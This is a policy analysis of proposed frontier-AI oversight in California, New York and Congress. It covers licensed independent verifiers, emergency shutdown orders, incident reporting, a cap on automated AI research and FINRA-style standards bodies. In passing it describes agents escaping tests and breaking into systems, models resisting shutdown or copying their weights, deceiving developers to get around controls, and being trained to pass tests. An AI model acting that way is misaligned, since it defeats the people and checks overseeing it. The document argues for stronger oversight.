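Companies may prefer a lenient verifier, so a verifier that wants their business has a reason to be lenient. Critics made the same complaint about credit-rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters.

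METR took no fee from Anthropic for its review. The pressure Saurous described comes from a company's control over access, because it can decline to work again with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Rules about fees would therefore solve only part of the problem. A verifier also needs a legal right to see models and data, a right the November report proposes.

The November report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. Good evidence for this comes from another field, in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat published in 2013. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that normally hired their own environmental auditors. For some of the factories, they arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by repeat measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely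 to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the results can't be attributed to assignment alone. Repeating a measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier than repeating a judgment about whether a model might escape control.

If developers can't choose their verifier, verifiers no longer compete for customers as the theory intends, and the state has to reward good work in some other way, such as by giving more assignments to those that find real problems. That trade-off seems worthwhile for frontier models, since competition would work poorly anyway with only a handful of customers who share an interest in lenient tests.

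The shortage of verifiers may be a bigger obstacle. Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every frontier company in depth. If only three or four organizations can do these audits, the state will hesitate to revoke a license, because the remaining organizations could not take on the extra work.

### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

Newsom changed his mind after the summer's hacking incidents. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend new rules on outside evaluators, incident reports and a "kill switch", some of which had been in the bill he vetoed. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and the four experts. Newsom released it on 18 November.

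The table compares the recommendations with existing state law, drawing on the accounts by the Governor of California, CalMatters and Wiblin.

| Subject | Existing law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary for frontier developers | Mandatory and continuous, by licensed IVOs |
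| Reportable incidents | Mainly those that cause death, injury or catastrophe | Any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt |
| Deadline for most reports | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No dedicated state power | A tested plan at each company, and shutdown orders |
| Use of AI in AI research | No specific limit | Disclosure of compute, and a state power to cap it |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Also contractors and former employees |

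The governor's summary refers to standards for "all AI companies", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower scope is more plausible because the report covers only catastrophic risk.

IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their findings without redactions. This is important because Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's public report. A company could still keep trade secrets from the public, but not from the state. According to Wiblin, a developer would also have to prove its own compliance. If it couldn't, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did.

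The report recommends a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, with the money going to CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers. The agencies that set standards and license verifiers would still depend on the state budget, which the Legislature and the governor negotiate each year.

### How a shutdown order would work

If an agent escaped from a security test at a San Francisco developer and started breaking into power companies' control systems, the developer would already have a shutdown plan. Under the recommendations, such plans must cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, in coordination with the cloud companies whose servers run the model, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent evaluators would have tested the plan beforehand, including against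 attempts by the model to resist shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere, and attempts by outsiders to take over the shutdown controls.

The developer would have the first responsibility to contain the agent and would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. The state could step in only if the developer failed or refused to act.

UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control before they could issue an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. If cutting the agent's internet connection would be enough, they couldn't order the developer to switch off a model that millions of people use.

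The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Immediate compliance is essential because an agent could do most of its damage before a judge had reviewed the case. Once the imminent danger had passed, the state would have to rescind the order. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

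Unlike the EU's powers, such an order could reach a model that is still in training and that no customer has used, and it wouldn't have to wait for a formal evaluation. But officials would need to find compelling evidence within hours, probably from the company resisting them. An IVO already working inside the developer would be the best source, so mandatory verification is a practical requirement for the shutdown power as well as a separate reform.

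The report acknowledges that the power has a technical limit. An order to the developer won't stop a model that has already copied itself to servers outside the developer's control, or one whose weights anyone can download. A mistaken order could also cost a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue about $55 million for each day that its models were offline, and its customers would lose a service that some of them rely on. The duty to use the least restrictive measure reduces these losses but can't eliminate them.

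### A cap on automated AI research

The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as happening with no human input. A rule that applied only once humans had no input would come too late, since the risk grows as AI does more of the work. Under the proposed mechanism, which is more gradual, developers would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

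A cap on the percentage of compute a developer may use for automated research does not limit the total amount of that research. A developer with a 20% cap that triples its compute can do three times as much automated research as before. The state could lower the percentage or set an absolute limit.

Definitions are a harder problem, as Wiblin recognizes. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training software is using AI for AI research in some sense, and so is a team that lets a thousand agents design experiments overnight. If the law doesn't separate the two clearly, companies will be able to label the second kind of work as the first. An auditor would need access to detailed records of computing jobs to tell the difference.

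The cap also has the least political support. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but not the cap.

### What the Legislature can do, and when

In September, neither candidate for governor would commit to Newsom's main safety measures, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra, who won, has since called the November report a starting point. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass his administration's draft legislation within 30 days, before he leaves office.

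That timetable is unrealistic in a regular session. Neither house may act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three-quarters of its members waive the rule. A bill introduced on 7 December would have to wait until 7 January, three days after Becerra takes office.

By 1 December Newsom had adjusted his plans. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he intended to issue an executive order the following week so agencies could prepare for the bills. State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

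An ordinary law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers can avoid the delay by passing an urgency measure, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each, though a few defections could defeat the strictest provisions. A bill in a special session would need only simple majorities. Under the state constitution, it would take effect on the 91st day after the session ends unless it was also an urgency measure, although Newsom has suggested that it would apply immediately. These delays matter for a rule meant to govern research that might speed up sharply within the year.

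### Would the courts allow it?

President Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, according to California Insider's *Newsom Signs Order Requiring AI Companies to Prevent Misuse*. California should therefore expect a lawsuit even if the developers cooperate. The most discussed argument against the state is that it would be regulating business beyond its borders. The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not favor local firms or burden interstate trade too heavily.

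California has a good precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The state had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were outside California. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that large effects in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid. By the same reasoning, California could probably require safety tests for models sold to Californians, wherever the developer trained them. The rule would apply equally to local and outside companies. A challenger could still argue that the burden on trade clearly exceeded the local benefits, but the justices disagreed about how far, if at all, judges should weigh the two.

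An order to stop training in a Texas data center is harder to defend, because it controls conduct in another state. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a California law that required sellers of art to pay royalties to the artist. The court ruled that the law could not cover sales outside California, even if the seller lived in California. A San Francisco developer that trains its models in Texas could rely on that decision. California would reply that the company's managers direct the training from San Francisco, and that the Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine behind the decision. The state's position would be much weaker if the managers had moved to Texas too.

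Due process is probably a smaller obstacle. A government normally has to hold a hearing before it takes away someone's property, but in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) the Supreme Court allowed officials to close dangerous mines immediately because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterward. The recommendations likewise provide for a prompt hearing after an immediate shutdown.

Developers may also claim that disclosure rules violate their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. Describing safety tests involves less opinion than explaining what counts as hate speech, and a requirement to report confidentially to a regulator is easier to defend in court than a requirement to make a public statement.

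Requirements for incident reports and tests for models on sale in California look fairly safe from legal challenge, and orders that halt training in another state look most vulnerable to it. A careful legislature would write them as separate provisions, so that a court could strike down one and leave the others in force.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315. California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026) describes lawmakers in both states as copying California.

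Neither state is home to most of the leading developers, so each depends more on its market than on any power to enter a laboratory. Both still put pressure on developers. A company that faces reporting deadlines of 72 hours in New York and 48 hours in California has little reason to run two systems and would probably use the shorter deadline for both.

In a joint letter published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the legislators behind the three laws urged frontier developers to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

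## A federal licensing office in the United States

The United States has no federal statute written for frontier models. The leading proposal for one is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create an office in the Department of Commerce to license private verifiers, and would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a dangerous model anywhere in the country. The House had not voted on it by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trahan is rewriting the bill for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

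The federal government has already stopped models without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A licensing statute would specify which official decides, on what evidence, and who can reverse the decision.

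### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill began as a bargain over state AI laws. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding them, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to join him. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined safety duties for large developers with federal preemption of state laws. For three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models.

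The draft gave oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department with the developers' consent. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* puts CAISI's proposed funding at $100 million a year for three years. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the draft's preemption of some state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI as saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

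The sponsors then split the package into separate bills because a single bill might have had to pass through eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July. The rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, which is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, supports the July bill, according to a statement by Trahan on Capitol Releases.

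### The under secretary and the verifiers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the rules, receive incident reports and license verifiers. The secretary of commerce, who serves at the president's pleasure, would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The office would have no more formal independence than the EU's AI Office, and Commerce also promotes American industry. The department's record on chip exports has already raised doubts. According to New York Times reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the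 department had followed proper procedure.

Only verifiers would need a license. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee, but they could train and release models without approval. The duties depend on a company's size, with revenue and spending counted over three years:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report with each new model |
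| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, including of internal models |

Under the revenue test, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if its internal models were the most advanced in the world. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them and, unlike the EU, could not designate individual models below the compute threshold. Increasingly capable models would therefore escape the law.

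The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
- procedures for licensing and supervising verifiers
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to require new disclosures

That is fast for a US agency, which must publish a proposal, take comments and answer the important ones. Suppose the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the office met its deadline in late August. If it licensed the first verifier three months later, the largest developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one, and the first report could arrive as late as May 2029. If the length of task that models can manage doubled every four months, the rate from METR's earlier tests, it would grow more than thirtyfold between the signing and the hiring deadline.

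The licensing rules would put some pressure on verifiers to be frank. The office would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Revocation would therefore be the main threat to a careless verifier, and as in California, the government would hesitate to revoke licenses while qualified verifiers were scarce.

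Developers would face less pressure to follow a verifier's advice. They would have 14 days to reply to its recommendations, but the bill sets no penalty for an inadequate reply itself. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have ways to make companies close safety gaps early. The office could partly achieve this by writing strict minimum requirements for frameworks, because violating those would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be less than 2% of a day's sales.

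Funding is another weak point. The July text authorizes no budget for the new office, and the registration fees may cover only the cost of the register.

### What developers would have to report

The U.S. House of Representatives' text defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
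- loss of control of a frontier model
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

A developer would have to report an incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

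The bill would require companies to report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which California's current law may not cover. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. After a configuration error like the one behind the Anthropic break-ins, a company could argue that it set up a test badly but never lost control of the model. The under secretary could require more information in the reports but has no explicit power to define loss of control.

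### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers would judge whether each of the largest developers achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's SB 53. It must also be the risk of an incident involving help with certain weapons, an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

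Weighing a model's benefits against its risks has some merit, because every frontier model carries some risk and a verifier who ignored benefits could reject them all. Drug regulators accept dangerous side effects in a medicine that saves enough lives, but they have trials that measure both. A verifier would have to guess at the benefits of a model nobody has used and the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

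Weighing expected benefits against expected deaths also favors release. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will kill a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives. US agencies typically value preventing a death at around $13 million, so the loss is valued at $13 billion and the model passes easily. By contrast, the American benchmark for severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core is less than one chance in 10,000 a year, and regulators don't loosen it when electricity becomes more valuable.

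Another flaw is that the test compares a model's total benefits with its risk, so a model whose benefits exceed its risk would pass even if the developer skipped a cheap precaution that would halve the danger. It would be better to ask whether each further precaution costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, as courts often do in negligence cases.

### The emergency power

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary would consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice, and could also act without a referral. An order could cover training and internal use as well as sales, so it would reach unreleased models, which largely escape the EU's rules. It would also reach data centers in Texas, where California's authority is doubtful.

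The first step is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as it was served. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary could choose the hearing officer. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, but the bill doesn't define that standard.

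A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. To continue it, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could lose about $2.5 billion if all its models were offline for 45 days. If the secretary then let the order lapse, no court would ever review the evidence. California's proposal, by contrast, would let a developer go to court immediately while obeying the order. Judges can hear urgent cases within days, so delaying review for weeks protects the secretary more than the public.

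The bill is also unclear about when the power applies. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers any material risk that exists today, even if the catastrophe might be years away. Fathom assumes a narrower reading, in which the catastrophe has to be close. Developers would surely argue for that reading in court, and a secretary who was unsure of winning might wait too long to use the power.

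An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of a model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it by having the model build a successor. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, about 18% of daily revenue for a developer with $20 billion a year. Some companies might pay that to stay ahead of a rival, but willful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison, which is a stronger deterrent.

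Finally, the emergency order would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer improvise export controls for that reason, as happened in June, but it could still impose them for another, such as keeping a model away from foreign rivals.

### Other designs for stopping a model

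Anthropic's draft bill gives the decision to a federal judge. The Commerce Department would have to apply for an order, and the danger would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or harm to 50 people. This would better protect developers against a secretary who wanted to punish one company or help another. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so the process need not be slow. But in both designs, nothing happens unless the secretary of commerce acts. Congress could fix this by letting a verifier or the under secretary take an urgent case directly to the judge.

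Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework built on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. NIST already has technical staff and relationships with developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with CAISI voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But NIST is a standards agency with little experience of giving orders, so it would need either new powers or another authority to act on its findings. Developers might also share less with CAISI if it could shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by giving enforcement to a separate office, but that office would have to hire new experts.

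Representative Pramila Jayapal, another Washington Democrat, would make companies prove their systems are safe. Under her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. An official with doubts could withhold approval, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the secretary has to justify stopping a model. But having Congress vote on individual companies would invite lobbying, and the framework doesn't define an AI company.

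A more modest bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, concerns the technical means to stop a model. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that July's bills in Congress included requirements for pre-deployment testing and a mandatory ability to shut down the most powerful systems. The ability to shut down a system would make any of the other designs more useful, because an order achieves nothing if the developer can't carry it out. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined in November, gives the House another bipartisan option if Obernolte and Trahan stop working together.

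### What changed in November

On 19 November Trahan's office released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) identifies the main change as "floor preemption". The July bill would override state laws on the subjects it covers, whether they are weaker or stronger. The revision would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's reporting, it would also broaden incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

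The new requirements would let the government see how much AI research a developer has handed over to AI. California has proposed capping that amount. The federal requirements would not go that far, but they would give officials in a state that wanted a cap audited figures to work from.

A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a state gave them 48 but covered only incidents that injured someone. Courts could compare the laws as a whole, which would make the result hard to predict, or compare each provision, which would require developers to follow a mixture of the two. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by specifying the second approach.

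### One national rule or many

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. Those states could argue that the word "new" exempts laws already in force. The three areas don't obviously include California's proposed shutdown orders or its cap on automated research, although a court might find that these conflict with the federal scheme.

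The best argument for a single rule is that a catastrophe would cross state borders. A model that escaped from a San Francisco developer could do damage in Ohio, where people can't vote for California's regulators. Federal orders would also avoid the legal doubts about whether a state can control data centers outside its borders. There are also so few qualified evaluators that having them repeat the same audit for several states would be wasteful.

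Industry groups argue more from cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. On the group's own assumptions, nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is weak evidence for the FRONTIER Act, which leaves most state AI laws in place. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the group, told a panel in December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. That argument does not apply to companies that have spent billions of dollars developing AI.

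The main argument for state regulation is that states have acted and Congress hasn't. Its supporters reasonably fear that preemption could replace working state laws with a federal law that a hostile administration declines to enforce. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader, a Republican, that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, wrote to Congress in June against preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The July bill partly addresses their objections by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers under the federal law, but they could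 not issue emergency orders or write stronger rules.

The two sides are closer on frontier models than their rhetoric suggests. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, told the same December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud. He objected to freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". A federal floor would suit that division well. Developers would lose some uniformity, but protection would remain in place if the federal government failed to act.

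The administration has so far tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. A president can sue a state or attach conditions to some funds, but can't repeal the state's laws by executive order.

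### The votes

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The House figures leave three seats unaccounted for. If every member voted and no Democrat defected, a bill would need the following Republican support:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
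| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

An override would be harder in the Senate, where it would need votes from 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators, than in the House, where it would need 31, or about 18% of the party's members. Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that wouldn't help them override a veto.

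President Trump's position is hard to predict. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that in March the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give rulemaking power to a new office. But by June Trump had asked developers to submit models for voluntary review. Strong preemption of state laws might win his signature but would lose many Democrats. The federal floor in Trahan's revision should please Democrats but makes it harder to find the four Republican senators needed. Broad preemption isn't popular with Republican senators either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, although that freeze didn't include federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

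Public opinion gives some Republicans a reason to cooperate. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In NBC's exit poll, a majority said that AI and data centers had mattered a great deal when they decided whom to vote for. But that question combined AI with data centers, and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no view on who should license verifiers.

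Supporters' best chance of beating a veto may be to attach AI rules to a bill that Republicans badly want. Lawmakers are already trying to add chip export controls to the annual defense bill. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, on a defense bill in January 2021, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Few members would risk military funding for a licensing office, but incident reporting or the emergency power might be small enough to include. After Trump's term ends in January 2029, the bill's sponsors would need four Republicans instead of 42 if the next president supported it and the Senate's balance stayed the same.

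## An industry-funded standards body and the White House accord

Some technology executives and federal officials want AI developers to fund a private body that would test frontier models under a public agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan. Both plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. No such body for AI exists yet. The United States instead has a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026.

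### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization. The industry funds it, and it writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In March 2025 FINRA oversaw 3,298 firms and 628,392 of their representatives, according to InvestmentNews' *Is FINRA on the ropes?* (2025).

Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join FINRA, which gets most of its income from members' fees. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

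To change a rule, FINRA sends a proposal to the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC can decide within 45 days but may take up to 240. It can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative.

If a broker lies to clients about a risky bond, FINRA's staff can demand his records and question him. Most such cases settle. Otherwise, a hearing panel decides and can fine him, suspend him or bar him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, Tierney (2024) asks whether a bar amounts to professional "capital punishment" and finds that FINRA has used it mainly for overt dishonesty and harm to investors.

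The courts have begun to limit these powers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC reviewed the decision, because Congress probably can't let a private body close a business on its own authority. *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that two other firms are challenging its enforcement powers as a whole. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would face the same objection, so a public agency would need to review its refusals quickly.

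### The Hassabis and Bessent plans

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body that would design tests for the most capable models. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests related to national security. A model would count as frontier-class if it scored high enough on a set of benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public.

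At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that an agent deceives people or gets around its safeguards. The body would revise the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually keep some secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

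Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer in a hurry could hand over its model much later. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, though it covered research across the company and not just one model. The framework also requires the test only for models deployed in the American market, so a developer could use an untested model internally to help build the next one.

Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking antitrust law, so Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law.

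Bessent's version would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal. In July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. Its supporters hoped to please both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and developers frustrated by June's improvised export controls. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

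The table sets the two plans beside Thomas's own, which is the most detailed.

| | Hassabis | Bessent | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Federal government, agency not named | SEC | A new Commerce Department agency built from CAISI |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Unclear in July | A levy on compute providers |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unclear | Independent governors outnumber industry's by two or three |
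| Who is covered | Models above benchmark thresholds | Unclear | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations, at first |
| Models used only internally | No specific test | Unclear | Must pass safety tests |

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's plan. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, is also drawn to the idea of a FINRA for AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agree on outside testing and on a body that can limit access to dangerous models. They have yet to agree on who would appoint the body's board or set its budget, the choices that matter most to its independence.

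### Five design problems

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy list five unsolved problems. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. The three think the FINRA model could work if its designers deal with these problems at the start.

Independence is first on their list. FINRA gives public governors a majority, but critics worry about "composition drift", in which those governors acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board moves closer to the industry. An AI body would also depend more on each funder than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so hardly any of them is essential to its budget. If five developers funded an AI body equally and one withdrew during the voluntary stage, the body would lose a fifth of its income.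 It would therefore be weakest in its first years, when it was deciding how strict the tests should be.

National security is another concern. Testing a frontier model, unlike examining a stockbroker, might uncover a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Putting it under the intelligence agencies would help protect its findings but could turn it into one of their branches. If the agencies stayed out, the United States might first learn of a dangerous capability when an adversary used it.

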